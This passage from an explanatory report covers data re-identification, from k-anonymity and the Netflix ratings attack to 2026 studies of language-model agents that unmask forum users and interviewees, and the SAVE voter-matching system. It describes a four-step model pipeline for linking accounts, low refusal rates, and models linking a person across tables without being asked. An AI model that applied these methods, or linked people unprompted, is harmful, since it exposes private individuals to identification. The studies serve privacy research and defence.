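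Sweeney's own example, a table of 11 patients with k set at 2, shows a weakness in the method. Two of the patients are black women born in 1965 whose ZIP codes begin with 0213. A voter list cannot show which record belongs to which woman, but both records give hypertension as the diagnosis, so anyone who knows that a particular woman is in the group learns her diagnosis. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, also notes in *The Curse of Dimensionality* that combining two k-anonymous tables may produce a table that is not k-anonymous.

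The publisher also has to know in advance which columns an outsider could match. Sweeney stated this as an assumption, and it is reasonable for a short hospital table, since voter lists include birth dates but not blood pressure. It is much less reasonable for a record of everything a person has bought or watched, because friends, colleagues and websites may each have information about a different part of it.

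### The Netflix ratings

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million for a better way to predict which films its customers would like. It published 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, about an eighth of its customers, for contestants to use. Each record listed a subscriber's ratings and their dates under a number instead of a name. Netflix responded to privacy concerns by saying that the file was only a small sample and that the company had altered some of the data. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, checked for alterations by comparing two acquaintances' own rating histories with their published records. At most one of 306 ratings had changed in one record, and at most five of 229 in the other.

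Their program starts with a few films that someone is known to have seen, perhaps with rough ratings and dates. It compares these with every record in three steps:

1. For each film that also appears in the record, it gives points according to how close the rating and the date are.
2. It multiplies those points by 1/log(s), where s is the number of subscribers who rated the film. A film that 100 people rated therefore counts two and a half times as much as one that 100,000 people rated.
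3. It compares the two highest totals. If the gap between them is no more than 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores, it reports no match.

Rare films get more weight for the same reason that rare surnames do in record linkage. The third step guards against false matches. Since seven out of eight customers were not in the file, a program that always chose the best candidate would usually have chosen the wrong person. To test this safeguard, Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted the record they were looking for and ran the program again. With enough known films, it usually reported correctly that the person was missing.

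The researchers tested their program on the Netflix data by taking a few ratings from a subscriber's record, adding errors, and checking whether the program could find the record again. Eight ratings were enough for 99 per cent of subscribers, even if two were completely wrong and the dates were up to 14 days out. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68 per cent. Without any dates, the program found 84 per cent from eight films outside the 500 most popular, even if two were wrong, and a colleague might learn that much from a conversation about films.

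These figures measure how distinctive the records were, not how many people could be named. To name people, Narayanan and Shmatikov needed a second source, so they used public ratings on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people often post under their real names. They collected ratings from only a few dozen users because the site's terms restricted automatic collection. The program matched two of them to records in the Netflix file. The best match was 28 standard deviations ahead of the next candidate for one user and 15 for the other, while the gap was no more than two for nearly all the rest. Gaps of 28 and 15 are very unlikely to be coincidence, but nobody confirmed either match. Apart from the researchers' own acquaintances, these were the only two people linked in an attack on nearly half a million records. Narayanan and Shmatikov called it a proof of concept and said it implied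 nothing about how many IMDb users could be found.

For those two users, the linked Netflix records revealed much more than their public ratings did. Narayanan and Shmatikov inferred one user's politics from his Netflix record, which included strong opinions on *Fahrenheit 9/11* and a documentary about Noam Chomsky.

k-anonymity could not have prevented this without ruining the data. Twenty yes-or-no columns allow about a million combinations, more than twice the number of subscribers in the file, and Netflix had thousands of films. Most subscribers had nobody else in the file whose list of films was even roughly similar to theirs. To put them into groups with identical records, Netflix would have had to delete most of the ratings that contestants needed.

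### Phone traces and larger crowds

Other researchers then measured how distinctive different kinds of record are. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied records of which antenna each mobile phone used and when. They picked places and times at random from a person's record and checked whether anyone else's record contained all of them. Four points were enough to single out 95 per cent of people. The experiment measured uniqueness and did not name anyone, although *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* describes it as identifying users "with an accuracy of 95%". Naming someone would require a second source that shows where they were at four particular times.

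Farzanehfar and colleagues (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested the objection that people look more distinctive in a small file than in a whole country. They used three months of records from a million people. Three points singled out 98 per cent of people in a sample of 100,000 and 93 per cent in the full million. They estimated that four points would still single out 93 per cent in a population of 60 million. The result varies between places. In Shenzhen, according to *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*, four points singled out about 75 per cent of people, and more points raised this only to about 80 per cent.

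Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, addressed the problem Barth-Jones had raised about people missing from the file. They built a statistical model that learns from an incomplete file how characteristics occur together, then estimates how likely a particular person is to be unique in the whole population. In tests on 210 populations, it scored between 0.84 and 0.97 at telling unique people from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They estimated from the model that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98 per cent of Americans in any data set. This estimate applies only when an attacker already knows a person's 15 attributes, correctly and in the same form as in the file. Few attackers know that much about a stranger, although a company with a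 detailed marketing profile might.

*A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, a later paper by the same three researchers (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025), examines how accuracy falls as the candidate pool grows. Its measure of accuracy is the share of people a method identifies correctly, including by lucky guesses, so if three people share the same details, each counts as one third. Among the 200 women in Marian's ZIP code, 58 per cent share their birthday with none of the others. Someone with a complete list who guessed in the remaining cases would be right about 77 per cent of the time overall. With 2,000 women, they would be right about 18 per cent of the time.

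Their formula predicts this decline from small tests. It has two parameters, one for how much information the known details carry on average and one for how often rare values occur. For example, a method that is right 99 per cent of the time among 100 people and 80 per cent among 1,000 should be right only about 21 per cent among 10,000. For pools ten times larger than those tested, the predictions were typically off by about 5 percentage points for exact matching and 10 for machine-learning methods.

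The decline differs greatly between methods. The formula predicts that one face-recognition program would pick the right person out of the world's 7.5 billion people 62 per cent of the time. A program that recognised authors by their writing style was accurate in small groups, but its predicted accuracy fell quickly beyond 100 to 1,000 people. Marian would be hard to find by that method among all the internet users in her country. The formula also assumes that the person is somewhere in the pool, so it overstates the accuracy an attacker could expect without knowing that.

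### Why there were so few known attacks

El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011) searched for cases of re-identification in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*. According to *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, they found only six attacks on health data, even though so many people are unique, and most were by researchers trying to prove a point. Only one of the six involved data that met an existing standard such as HIPAA, and it succeeded for 0.013 per cent of patients.

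Barth-Jones describes an experiment for the US health department that had a similar result. A team tried to match about 15,000 hospital records, prepared under the HIPAA rules, to an expensive commercial database. The hospital system checked the suspected matches against its own files and found that two were right. Even on very cautious assumptions about what an intruder might know, the team put the risk of re-identification below 0.22 per cent.

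El Emam and his co-authors had a commercial interest in the subject. In a 2015 correction, they disclosed that he had founded Privacy Analytics and that all of them did consulting work on de-identification. This does not make the review's count wrong, but there are better reasons not to rely on it too heavily. A researcher who re-identifies a patient publishes the result, while an insurer or a blackmailer would keep quiet. Some attacks outside health care also did harm. Powar and Beresford mention a Catholic priest who was outed through advertising data that anyone could buy.

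Much health data also falls outside the federal standard. *Risks to Patient Privacy*, which describes the re-identification of patients in hospital data from Maine and Vermont, explains that each state decides how to protect the records it shares. Most states use some version of the HIPAA method, but a version that keeps more detail may protect people less. Rocher and colleagues also point out that a few people can be easy to identify even when the average success rate is low. If the average is 5 per cent, for example, someone with a rare disease in a small town could still face a much higher risk.

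The review and the experiment are good evidence that coarse dates and postcodes prevent simple matching against lists of names and addresses. They provide little evidence about long records, such as film ratings or phone traces, in which almost everyone is unusual in some way.

### A second file with the same columns

All these attacks needed a second source that described people in comparable terms. Sweeney told Health Data Management, a trade publication, that any unique combination of details could re-identify someone if it appeared in both a named file and a nameless one. For Weld the combination was three columns, and for the IMDb users it was a set of films with ratings and dates. The named file could be hard to get. According to a study that Barth-Jones cites, re-identifying one person through voter lists cost from nothing to $17,000, depending on the state.

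Later methods worked with looser matches. *Expanding the attack surface* describes a program that builds profiles of people's movements or grocery shopping. The program's accuracy fell only slowly as the data set grew, but it still had to compare data of the same kind, such as movements with movements.

None of these programs could have identified Marian from her forum posts. The posts have no columns for her employer, her town or her daughters' ages, and no public list records who works in payroll, has twins and lives in a town that flooded. People could already identify someone from such text by reading it. In 2006 the internet company AOL published its users' search queries under numbers instead of names, and outsiders identified some users from the names and places in their queries. But somebody had to read the queries, guess what they implied about the person and look for someone who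 fitted, then start again for the next user.

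## The 2026 experiments: language models that re-identify online accounts

Language models can now do that reading, guessing and searching for one user after another. In February 2026, Lermen and colleagues measured how often this produces the right name. They first tested an agent that looked for one person at a time on the open web, then a program that compared thousands of accounts on one site with profiles on another.

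Earlier research had automated part of this task. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues showed in *Beyond Memorization* that language models could infer a writer's location, occupation and income from online posts. A later program, AutoProfiler, extracted such traits with 85 to 92 per cent accuracy, according to Lermen and colleagues, but its developers still searched LinkedIn by hand for the people with those traits.

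### An agent with a search engine

To check a program's answers, researchers need accounts whose owners they already know. Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, user names, personal web addresses and anything else that would lead straight to the person in a search. It kept universities, interests, local businesses and the names of colleagues. The agent then had to identify the user from the summary or give no answer.

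It correctly named 226 of the 338 (67 per cent) and gave 25 wrong names, for a precision of 90 per cent. In nearly all the other cases it gave no name. Each profile cost $1 to $4, so each correct name cost roughly $1.50 to $6.

The agent did less well in two small tests on Reddit. It identified 13 of 25 academics and named the wrong person five times. It also identified nine of 36 people who had asked for comments on their CVs in a software-engineering forum, and made one mistake. Lermen and colleagues think the second group was harder because many of its members had discussed ordinary software topics without mentioning an employer or a project. Marian would probably be hard to find for a similar reason, since payroll clerks seldom publish anything about their work, though the flood and the twins would help a searcher.

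### The interviewed scientists

None of these users had tried to hide their identities. A more realistic test became possible in December 2025, when the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, 125 of them with scientists. An AI program had conducted the interviews, and Anthropic had removed some identifying details.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) selected 24 scientists whose interviews seemed to describe published work and had an agent search for the publications. The agent reported very high confidence in seven cases, and Li accepted six after comparing the transcripts with the papers. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Some of the publications were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have one author, while a paper with several authors only narrows the possibilities.

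Three other attempts followed. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 of the scientists. By their own check, it identified nine, named the wrong person for two, and refused or gave no answer for the other 22. Ko, Jeong and colleagues confirmed six identities in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) but could not tell whether they were the same six that Li had found. For *AgentDoxx* (2026), Wen and Li searched all 1,250 interviews and counted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. They found 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent of the interviews.

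Nobody outside Anthropic can check these counts against the participants' names, so they all depend on the researchers' judgement. Repeating a search doesn't prove the answer is right, because the same wrong person may come up each time. Nine is 27 per cent of the 33 scientists Lermen and colleagues chose for having talked about past research, but 7 per cent of all 125 scientists.

Even a few correct matches could do harm. Li notes that some scientists criticised their collaborators, admitted doubts about their own skills, or described uses of AI that an employer or journal might forbid. The interviewer's follow-up questions often drew out the details that made a project recognisable. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Yet its interviewer had told people in the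 general-workforce group that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you".

### Four steps for thousands of accounts

An agent on the open web gives no idea of how many people it is choosing between. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system that searches a fixed candidate pool in four steps:

1. **Extract.** A language model reads a person's posts and lists what they reveal, such as a job, a town or a hobby.
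2. **Search.** The program retrieves the candidates whose lists are closest in meaning, as EnsembleLink does with records.
3. **Reason.** A language model compares the best candidates with the target and picks one.
4. **Calibrate.** The program estimates how likely each proposed match is to be right and discards those below a chosen threshold.

The last three steps closely resemble blocking, scoring and thresholds in Splink. The extraction step is new. It turns free text into data a program can compare, so the two sources no longer need the same columns.

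In the main test, the program searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles. Lermen and colleagues also adapted the method Narayanan and Shmatikov had used on the Netflix ratings. The table shows what share of the 987 each method found when the researchers set the threshold for a given precision.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
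|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four steps | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99 per cent precision, the full program would name about 445 people correctly and four or five wrongly. The test may understate how well the older method works, because it was designed for film ratings and was applied here to 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as employers and programming languages. But the program that only extracted and searched also did badly at 99 per cent precision. Much of the improvement therefore came from having a language model compare the candidates.

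Recall fell slowly as the pool of candidates grew. At 90 per cent precision, the program found 68.3 per cent of its targets among 1,000 candidates and 55.2 per cent among 89,000. Each tenfold increase lowered recall by about nine percentage points, and a straight line through the results gives 45 per cent among a million candidates and 27 per cent among 100 million. The 27 per cent figure is little more than a guess, because it extends the line to a pool more than a thousand times larger than any tested. The measured results also vary. For the same 89,000 candidates at 99 per cent precision, the pool-size test gave a recall of 33.0 per cent instead of 45.1.

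Lermen and colleagues also tested how much a person has to reveal for their accounts to be linked. They took 9,781 Reddit users who had posted in the site's main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones, and treated the two sets of posts as separate accounts. The program could use only which films people had discussed, when, and how much they seemed to like them.

| Films discussed in both places | Users | Recall at 90% precision |
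|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% |
| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% |

Overall recall was only 8.5 per cent because nearly half of the users had just one film in common between the two sets, and taste in films is weak evidence of identity unless someone has discussed many of them.

Another test split all the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later set, with a year's gap between them, and looked for each user's later comments in a pool of 10,000. The program correctly matched 67.3 per cent of users at 90 per cent precision and 38.4 per cent at 99 per cent. Users' towns, jobs and hobbies had often stayed the same over the year, although current events and passing interests had changed.

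### Who took part in the tests

People who link their forum account to their CV have little reason to be careful about what they post. A language model can delete their names afterwards, but it leaves many details that a more careful person would never have posted. The Reddit tests have a different bias because they split one account in two, and its owner had no reason to write differently in each half. A person with a secret second account might avoid certain subjects there. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may therefore be too high for ordinary pseudonymous users.

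They are more confident in their precision, arguing that a well-calibrated program has no reason to give more wrong names for an average user than for the people they tested. This is only partly reassuring, because precision also depends on the number of right names. The agent in the Hacker News test gave 226 right names and 25 wrong ones. If it made the same 25 mistakes among more cautious users but correctly named only a tenth as many, its precision would fall from 90 per cent to just under half.

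Some of the posts may also have been in the models' training data. Lermen and colleagues point out that results improved when a model spent longer reasoning, so memorization alone can't explain them. For someone whose posts are in the training data, it makes little practical difference whether memorization or reasoning led to their name.

### Targets who are not in the pool

In all these tests, every target had a match in the pool. Someone trying to identify the users of a real forum wouldn't know how many of them were in it. Let *s* be the share of targets who are in the pool, *R* the recall, *W* the share of those targets who get a wrong name, and *F* the share of people outside the pool who get a name anyway. Then

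precision = *sR* / (*sR* + *sW* + (1 − *s*)*F*)

A program with a recall of 50 per cent, and with *W* and *F* both at 2 per cent, would have a precision of 96 per cent if every target were in the pool. Its precision would still be 93 per cent if half the targets were in the pool, but would fall to 20 per cent if only one in 100 were.

The program can raise its threshold so that it names fewer people. Lermen and colleagues estimated the effect by adding 5,000 Reddit users who had no match in the pool. They calculated that if only one target in 10,000 had a match, the program could still find about 9 per cent of those matches at 90 per cent precision.

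A test on 5,000 unmatched people is too small to establish that result. If 100 of a million targets were in the pool, the program would name nine of the 100 correctly and could give a wrong name to only one of the other 999,900. To get this result, the program must have named none of the 5,000 unmatched people in the test, but its true error rate could still be as high as three in 5,000. Even at one in 5,000, it would give about 200 wrong names for every nine right ones, a precision of 4 per cent.

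Anyone who tries to identify users across a whole site should therefore expect many false matches. The risk of being identified is much greater when the searcher already has a short list of candidates. If Marian's hospital suspects that one of its 2,000 employees wrote the forum posts, the pool is small and she is certainly in it. The hospital's own files also show who works in payroll and who has twins.

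### Other data and newer models

Ko and colleagues tested general-purpose models on the Netflix and AOL files. In the Netflix test, they gave each model a few of one customer's ratings, with errors added, and asked it to find that customer's record among 1,000. With two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79.2 per cent of the time and Claude 4.5 53.3 per cent, compared with 56.0 to 60.2 per cent for Narayanan and Shmatikov's method. With eight ratings, the models and the older method all found the right record at least 97 per cent of the time, so the language models added little.

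From the AOL data, the researchers chose 40 search histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. An agent with web access proposed names, and the researchers confirmed ten from public evidence. Because they had picked promising histories, the success rate of ten in 40 can't be generalized to all AOL users.

Ko and colleagues also found that models sometimes link people without being asked. They gave models pairs of tables that had exactly one person in common, listed under a code in one table, and asked ordinary business questions, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 pointed out the shared person in 77 per cent of cases, o4-mini in 40 per cent and GPT-5 in 13 per cent. Each table had only ten records, which made the overlap easy to find. Still, an analyst who asked only about spending could learn which customer wrote an anonymous review.

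The models in the February experiments are now about a year old. Wen and Li tested newer ones on fictional interviews based on people whose identities they knew. They started with 822 people who had introduced themselves in public question-and-answer sessions on Reddit, and collected facts from web pages those people had linked to. A language model then wrote interviews that included some of the facts but no names. Readers could not tell these interviews from real ones. The five best of 15 set-ups each identified 47 to 48 per cent of the people, and two of those five used models that anyone can download and run.

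Many of the 822 were journalists, film-makers or company founders, who are easier to find online than most people. The results also varied by job. Counting only high-confidence answers, the set-ups found on average 51 per cent of the professors but 6 per cent of the actors. A professor's university, subject and publications point to one person, whereas a film credit is shared by dozens of actors.

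When Wen and Li turned off web search, three of the downloadable models still identified 15 to 28 per cent of the people. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested this ability by itself, giving models one piece of writing, with no search engine or list of candidates, and asking who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, gave the correct user name for 31 per cent of 1,258 new Reddit comments. Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, did so for 17 per cent.

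Fable 5.2 also correctly identified who wrote 55 per cent of about 15,000 confidential reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so it could not have memorised who wrote them. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving it a list of 3,672 reviewers to choose from raised its accuracy from 55 to 76 per cent.

Accuracy depended mainly on how much of a person's writing the model had probably seen in training. Fable 5.2 identified 69 per cent of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year. The figure was 13 per cent for people with one to 50 posts and 2 per cent for those with none. Rocher and his co-authors predicted a limit of 100 to 1,000 candidates for recognition by writing style, but this limit no longer holds for very active writers.

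The risk is to unsigned writing elsewhere, since a Reddit comment already shows its author's user name. If Marian were one of her forum's busiest members and answered an anonymous staff survey, a model might connect her answer to her forum account. That would give the hospital a user name rather than her legal name, but it could then read four years of her posts for clues to who she is.

Conversations with chatbots carry a similar risk. Some companies relay people's questions to a chatbot so that the provider sees the text but not the account behind it. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tested whether a provider could match such conversations to users it already knew. The provider could link at least one conversation to the right person for 50 to 75 per cent of about 30 programmers, but for at most about 10 per cent of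 users in a larger, more general collection. In both cases the researchers allowed the matching program to give a known user's name to 10 per cent of people the provider didn't know. If the general collection contained equal numbers of known and unknown users, at least half of the names the program assigned would be wrong.

### Rewriting the text

Organisations that publish interviews or chat logs usually run software that masks names, places and dates. Wen and Li compared this masking with stronger methods on 143 of their fictional interviews. At least one set-up had already solved each of these interviews.

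| What the researchers changed | Identified, average of 12 set-ups | Identified, most successful set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 97% |
| Masked names, places and similar details | 62% | 85% |
| Masked them and paraphrased the text | 46% | 66% |
| Deleted the passages most likely to identify the person | 35% | 56% |
| Replaced identifying details with false ones | 34% | 57% |

The last column matters more because an attacker can choose the best model available. Masking gives little protection because the clues are often in ordinary words, such as a job described together with a project and the years it lasted. False details worked better, but some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. At least one set-up still identified 99 of the 143 people. False details would also make the interviews useless for many kinds of research.

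Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tried to prevent re-identification while keeping the text useful. They worked with 53 of the real Anthropic interviews that an agent had already matched to a person or a small group. After name masking, agents still identified between 26 and 40 of the 53, depending on the model. A program by Staab and colleagues repeatedly edits a text until a model can no longer infer traits such as age, location and occupation. It reduced the number identified to between 10 and 12. The paper's new method, AURA, uses a web-searching model to look for details that could identify the particular person, then rewrites only the passages that reveal those details. It reduced the number to between zero and seven.

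The protection methods also removed information. Li and colleagues measured how many connections between a person's background and their opinions or habits a reader could still recover. Name masking preserved 96 per cent of these connections, AURA 72 to 76 per cent and the earlier rewriting program 66 per cent. A method based on differential privacy protected all 53 people at its strictest setting, but preserved none of the connections. At its loosest setting it preserved 59 per cent, and agents identified between four and ten people.

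Simple paraphrasing takes less work but protects less. When Desai and colleagues had a model disguise the style of Reddit comments, the share that Opus 5.5 attributed to the right author fell from 16.8 to 10.4 per cent. For private peer reviews, it fell from about 41 to 15 per cent. Pham and colleagues found that rewriting chatbot questions made almost no difference to whether a provider could recognise the user, probably because people keep asking about the same things.

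Most of these tests used models that are no longer the best. Once a text is public, its author can't disguise it further when a better model comes out. An organisation that relies on rewriting should therefore test the rewritten text against several current models before publishing, and assume that later models will be better at identifying who wrote it.

### Refusals, limits on collection and posting less

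Providers could train their models to refuse to identify people, but the models rarely refuse at present. Desai and colleagues found that the two most cautious models refused fewer than 2 per cent of requests made through the interface that developers use. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but for only 14 through the developers' interface. This suggests that providers could raise the refusal rate. Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can reliably detect misuse, because summarising, searching and ranking have many legitimate uses. Providers also cannot control models that people have downloaded, and such models were among the best in Wen and Li's test.

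A company can also instruct a model not to identify anyone. In Wen and Li's test, this reduced the average success rate from 75 to 22 per cent, more than any change to the text did. However, in 37 per cent of the cases in which a model withheld the name, its searches had already found it, so the name might remain in the company's logs. Ko and colleagues found that a similar instruction cut Claude 4.5's unrequested links from 77 to 7 per cent, with little effect on its ordinary work. Such instructions help prevent accidental linking by an employee or an assistant, but someone who wants the name will leave them out.

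Websites could make it harder to copy posts in bulk by limiting how many a program may download and by blocking automated collection. Lermen and colleagues recommend these measures but did not measure their effect. They should hinder programs that need tens of thousands of candidate accounts, but would do little against an agent investigating one person, who may have posted only a few hundred times. They also would not protect the Reddit comments already in large public archives, which Lermen and colleagues used for their tests.

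The results for film fans and busy Reddit users suggest that people can protect themselves by revealing less. They don't show how much any one person would gain by cutting back, because people who post a lot probably differ in other ways from those who don't. Deleting old posts removes them from the site but not from archives or from models that have already learned from them. Marian joined her forum to talk about giving up alcohol, which she can hardly do without mentioning her work and family. The test with a year's gap suggests that opening a new account would help her little if she kept writing about the same job, town and two daughters.

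## SAVE: joining voter rolls to Social Security and immigration records

Marian Holt's voter registration is much easier to link than her forum posts. A computer can match it to her Social Security file if her election office has her Social Security number, or even just the last four digits. For decades, law and the design of government computers kept the two files apart. That ended in May 2025, when the US government changed who could search which records and connected the files through SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), an online service that tells public agencies whether someone is a citizen. The matching uses a shared number and no language model, and the government has described it to the courts in detail.

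### From single queries to whole voter rolls

Congress ordered the creation of SAVE in 1986 so that states could check the immigration status of people applying for benefits. Officials looked up one person at a time, usually by alien registration number, which immigration authorities give to foreigners. Solicitor General D. John Sauer wrote in *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court*, the government's 2026 request to the Supreme Court, that states have used SAVE to check voters since 2005. But election offices often don't know a voter's alien registration number, and people born in the United States don't have one.

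| | Before May 2025 | Since May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Mainly immigrants and naturalised citizens | Anyone with a Social Security number |
| Number needed | One from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | That, or a full or partial Social Security number |
| Size of a query | One person | A spreadsheet of many people |
| Records searched | DHS and some State and Justice Department files | Those and the Social Security master file |

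Two barriers had kept Marian out of SAVE. The first was that SAVE was built to check immigrants, so it did not cover people born in the country. The second was a deliberate restriction on sharing Social Security records. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan (2026), in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, recounts that the first Social Security regulation, in 1937, barred staff from disclosing anyone's records. Congress wrote the rule into law two years later. Engineers could have removed the first barrier on request, but removing the second required a claim of legal authority.

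### One voter's record, step by step

Suppose Marian has a colleague, Ines Duarte, a nurse from Brazil. Ines got a Social Security number when she started work in 2011, became a citizen in 2019 and registered to vote. Court papers from both sides, and the D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), describe what happens when a state checks its voters.

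1. An election official fills in a spreadsheet with each voter's name, date of birth and Social Security number, along with the reason for the check. For Ines the official has only the last four digits. The official uploads the file to SAVE.
2. SAVE sends the details to the Social Security Administration, which searches its master file. The agency reports separately whether the number, name and birth date match. It also returns a citizenship code, whether the person was born abroad or has died, and an alien registration number if it has one. Because the state gave only four digits for Ines, the agency sends DHS all nine.
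3. Marian's file marks her as a citizen, so her check ends here. Ines's file still has the code for a foreigner with permission to work. If it also contains her alien registration number, SAVE goes on to search up to 16 further federal systems, where it should find her naturalisation.
4. If those systems don't confirm that she is a citizen, an analyst reviews the case by hand and may consult paper records.
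5. SAVE tells the state that Ines is a citizen, gives another status such as "Lawful Permanent Resident", or asks for more information. Unless the answer is "citizen", the standard agreement with DHS requires the state to ask her for proof.

If neither the state nor the Social Security file has an immigration number for Ines, SAVE stops after the second step and asks the state to supply one. The state probably can't, in which case DHS never looks for the record that would clear her, even though its own staff handle naturalisations.

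Identifying the right person is the easy part. Two strangers share the last four digits of a Social Security number about once in 10,000 comparisons. They would match on those digits, surname, first name and birth date about once in six trillion comparisons, using the illustrative chances given earlier for names and birth dates. Relatives and typing errors can still cause mistakes, as they do in Splink, but a language model would do little to improve the matching.

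### Why a correct match can give a wrong answer

Ines's problem is that her own file is out of date. Naturalised citizens don't have to tell the Social Security Administration about their change of citizenship until they ask for a replacement card or claim a benefit. Until then, the agency may still list them as foreigners. A stricter matching threshold would not help, because the program has already matched Ines to the right file.

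The agency has said that its citizenship data are accurate for its own programmes but "may not be current" for other uses. That standard is reasonable for Social Security, because citizens and foreigners with permission to work both pay contributions. An outdated citizenship code does little harm until somebody uses it to decide who can vote. In internal privacy reviews in July and September 2025, which Sooknanan quotes, DHS warned that shortfalls in accuracy "could cause incomplete or false results". SAVE nevertheless treats the Social Security data as correct.

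Better record linkage might reduce these errors. When no immigration number is available, a program like Splink could search naturalisation records by name and birth date, which would probably clear many people in Ines's position. But it would also introduce the errors described earlier, such as missing people who changed their names when they became citizens.

### How many flagged voters are citizens

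In October 2025, Texas announced that it had run its roll of about 18 million voters through SAVE and found 2,724 potential noncitizens, or roughly one in 6,600. The state said that if it judged any of them to be noncitizens who had voted, it would refer them to its attorney general for investigation.

Counties then checked the names. In Denton County, at least 12 of the 84 people flagged (14 per cent) turned out to be citizens. In Travis County, an investigation found that 25 per cent of the people flagged had already proved their citizenship. Texas did not dispute this figure in court.

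Both percentages are minimums because they count only people confirmed as citizens. A citizen who never opened the county's letter still counts as a suspected noncitizen. If the two rates applied to the whole state, between about 390 and 680 of the 2,724 would be citizens. This is a rough estimate because the two counties are not a random sample.

An total of 680 errors among 18 million voters would be one in 26,000, so an official could truthfully call the check more than 99.99 per cent accurate. But one flag in four would be wrong, because very few people on the roll are noncitizens. Neither figure measures the risk to someone like Ines. That would require dividing the errors by the number of naturalised voters, who bear nearly all the risk from outdated citizenship codes. The share of noncitizens that SAVE catches is also unknown, because nobody has counted those it missed.

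Twenty-seven states had agreed to use the new system on their voter rolls. Sauer reports 59.7 million voter checks between January 2025 and April 2026, though some may have been repeat checks of the same person. Before the courts intervened, SAVE was handling more than a million requests for all purposes each day.

Sauer stressed that the challengers had found only four citizens whom Texas had asked for proof of citizenship. Two of them supplied it and stayed on the roll. The other two were still off the roll when they testified, and one of them had lost her registration without knowing it. Four is a poor measure of the error rate because the challengers were looking for members willing to testify and needed only one to bring the case. Denton County alone had at least 12 wrongly flagged citizens.

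Sauer's better argument was that the new SAVE can confirm many more citizens than the old one, and that no court had found it less accurate. This is probably right for any single query. But a more accurate check can still wrongly flag more people if officials use it on far more of them. A state could not have put 18 million people through the old system, which searched for one person at a time by immigration number, so it would probably never have flagged Ines.

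### What the Privacy Act and the 1988 matching act require

In the 1960s, officials proposed a national data centre that would combine many agencies' files, probably by Social Security number. Public outcry led to the Privacy Act of 1974, which bars an agency from disclosing a record about a person to anyone else, including another agency, without that person's written consent, unless an exception applies.

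The Privacy Act's most important exception for data sharing is the routine use. A disclosure qualifies, regardless of how often the agency makes it, if the agency has published a notice describing it and its purpose is compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. The compatibility requirement is the Act's version of purpose limitation. Courts have interpreted "compatible" as requiring a meaningful degree of convergence between the two purposes.

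Agencies must give the public at least 30 days to comment before they begin a new use of records. People can also see their own records and ask for corrections. Agencies must keep records accurate enough to make fair decisions about people.

Agencies publish notices of routine uses in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, which very few people read. Ines would be unlikely to learn from a notice that her application for a Social Security number could affect her vote. The notices mainly help organisations with lawyers, who can object on behalf of people like her.

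Congress passed the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act in 1988. Before two agencies run a matching programme, they must sign an agreement that sets out its purpose, legal authority, records, expected results and safeguards, and a board within each agency must review it. If a match turns up information against a person, the agency must normally verify it independently, tell the person, and give them time to contest it before cutting a benefit or taking other adverse action. This rule addresses false matches and outdated records, since a match is normally only a reason to investigate.

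The act, however, mainly covers comparisons used to check eligibility for federal benefits, recover payments or compare federal payroll files. Voting is none of these, so it is unclear whether the verification rule protects voters. In EPIC's *LWV Combined Reply and Opp to DHS Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the challengers argued that the government had violated the matching requirements, but Sooknanan decided the case on other grounds. The standard SAVE agreement does require states to seek additional verification and to give notice and a hearing, or other due process, before removing a voter. But that agreement is a contract between two governments, which a voter may find harder to enforce than a right in a statute.

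The 1988 act also says that nothing in it authorises a national data bank that combines agencies' records on individuals. This wording only withholds permission, so the act doesn't clearly prohibit a data bank that another law authorises.

### Two executive orders and a late notice

In March 2025 President Donald Trump signed two orders that pushed agencies to join their files. Executive Order 14243, of 20 March, treated separate files as "information silos" that conceal waste and fraud. It directed agency heads to give designated federal officials access to all unclassified records and to remove internal rules that prevented sharing. It also sought federal access to data from state programmes that receive federal money.

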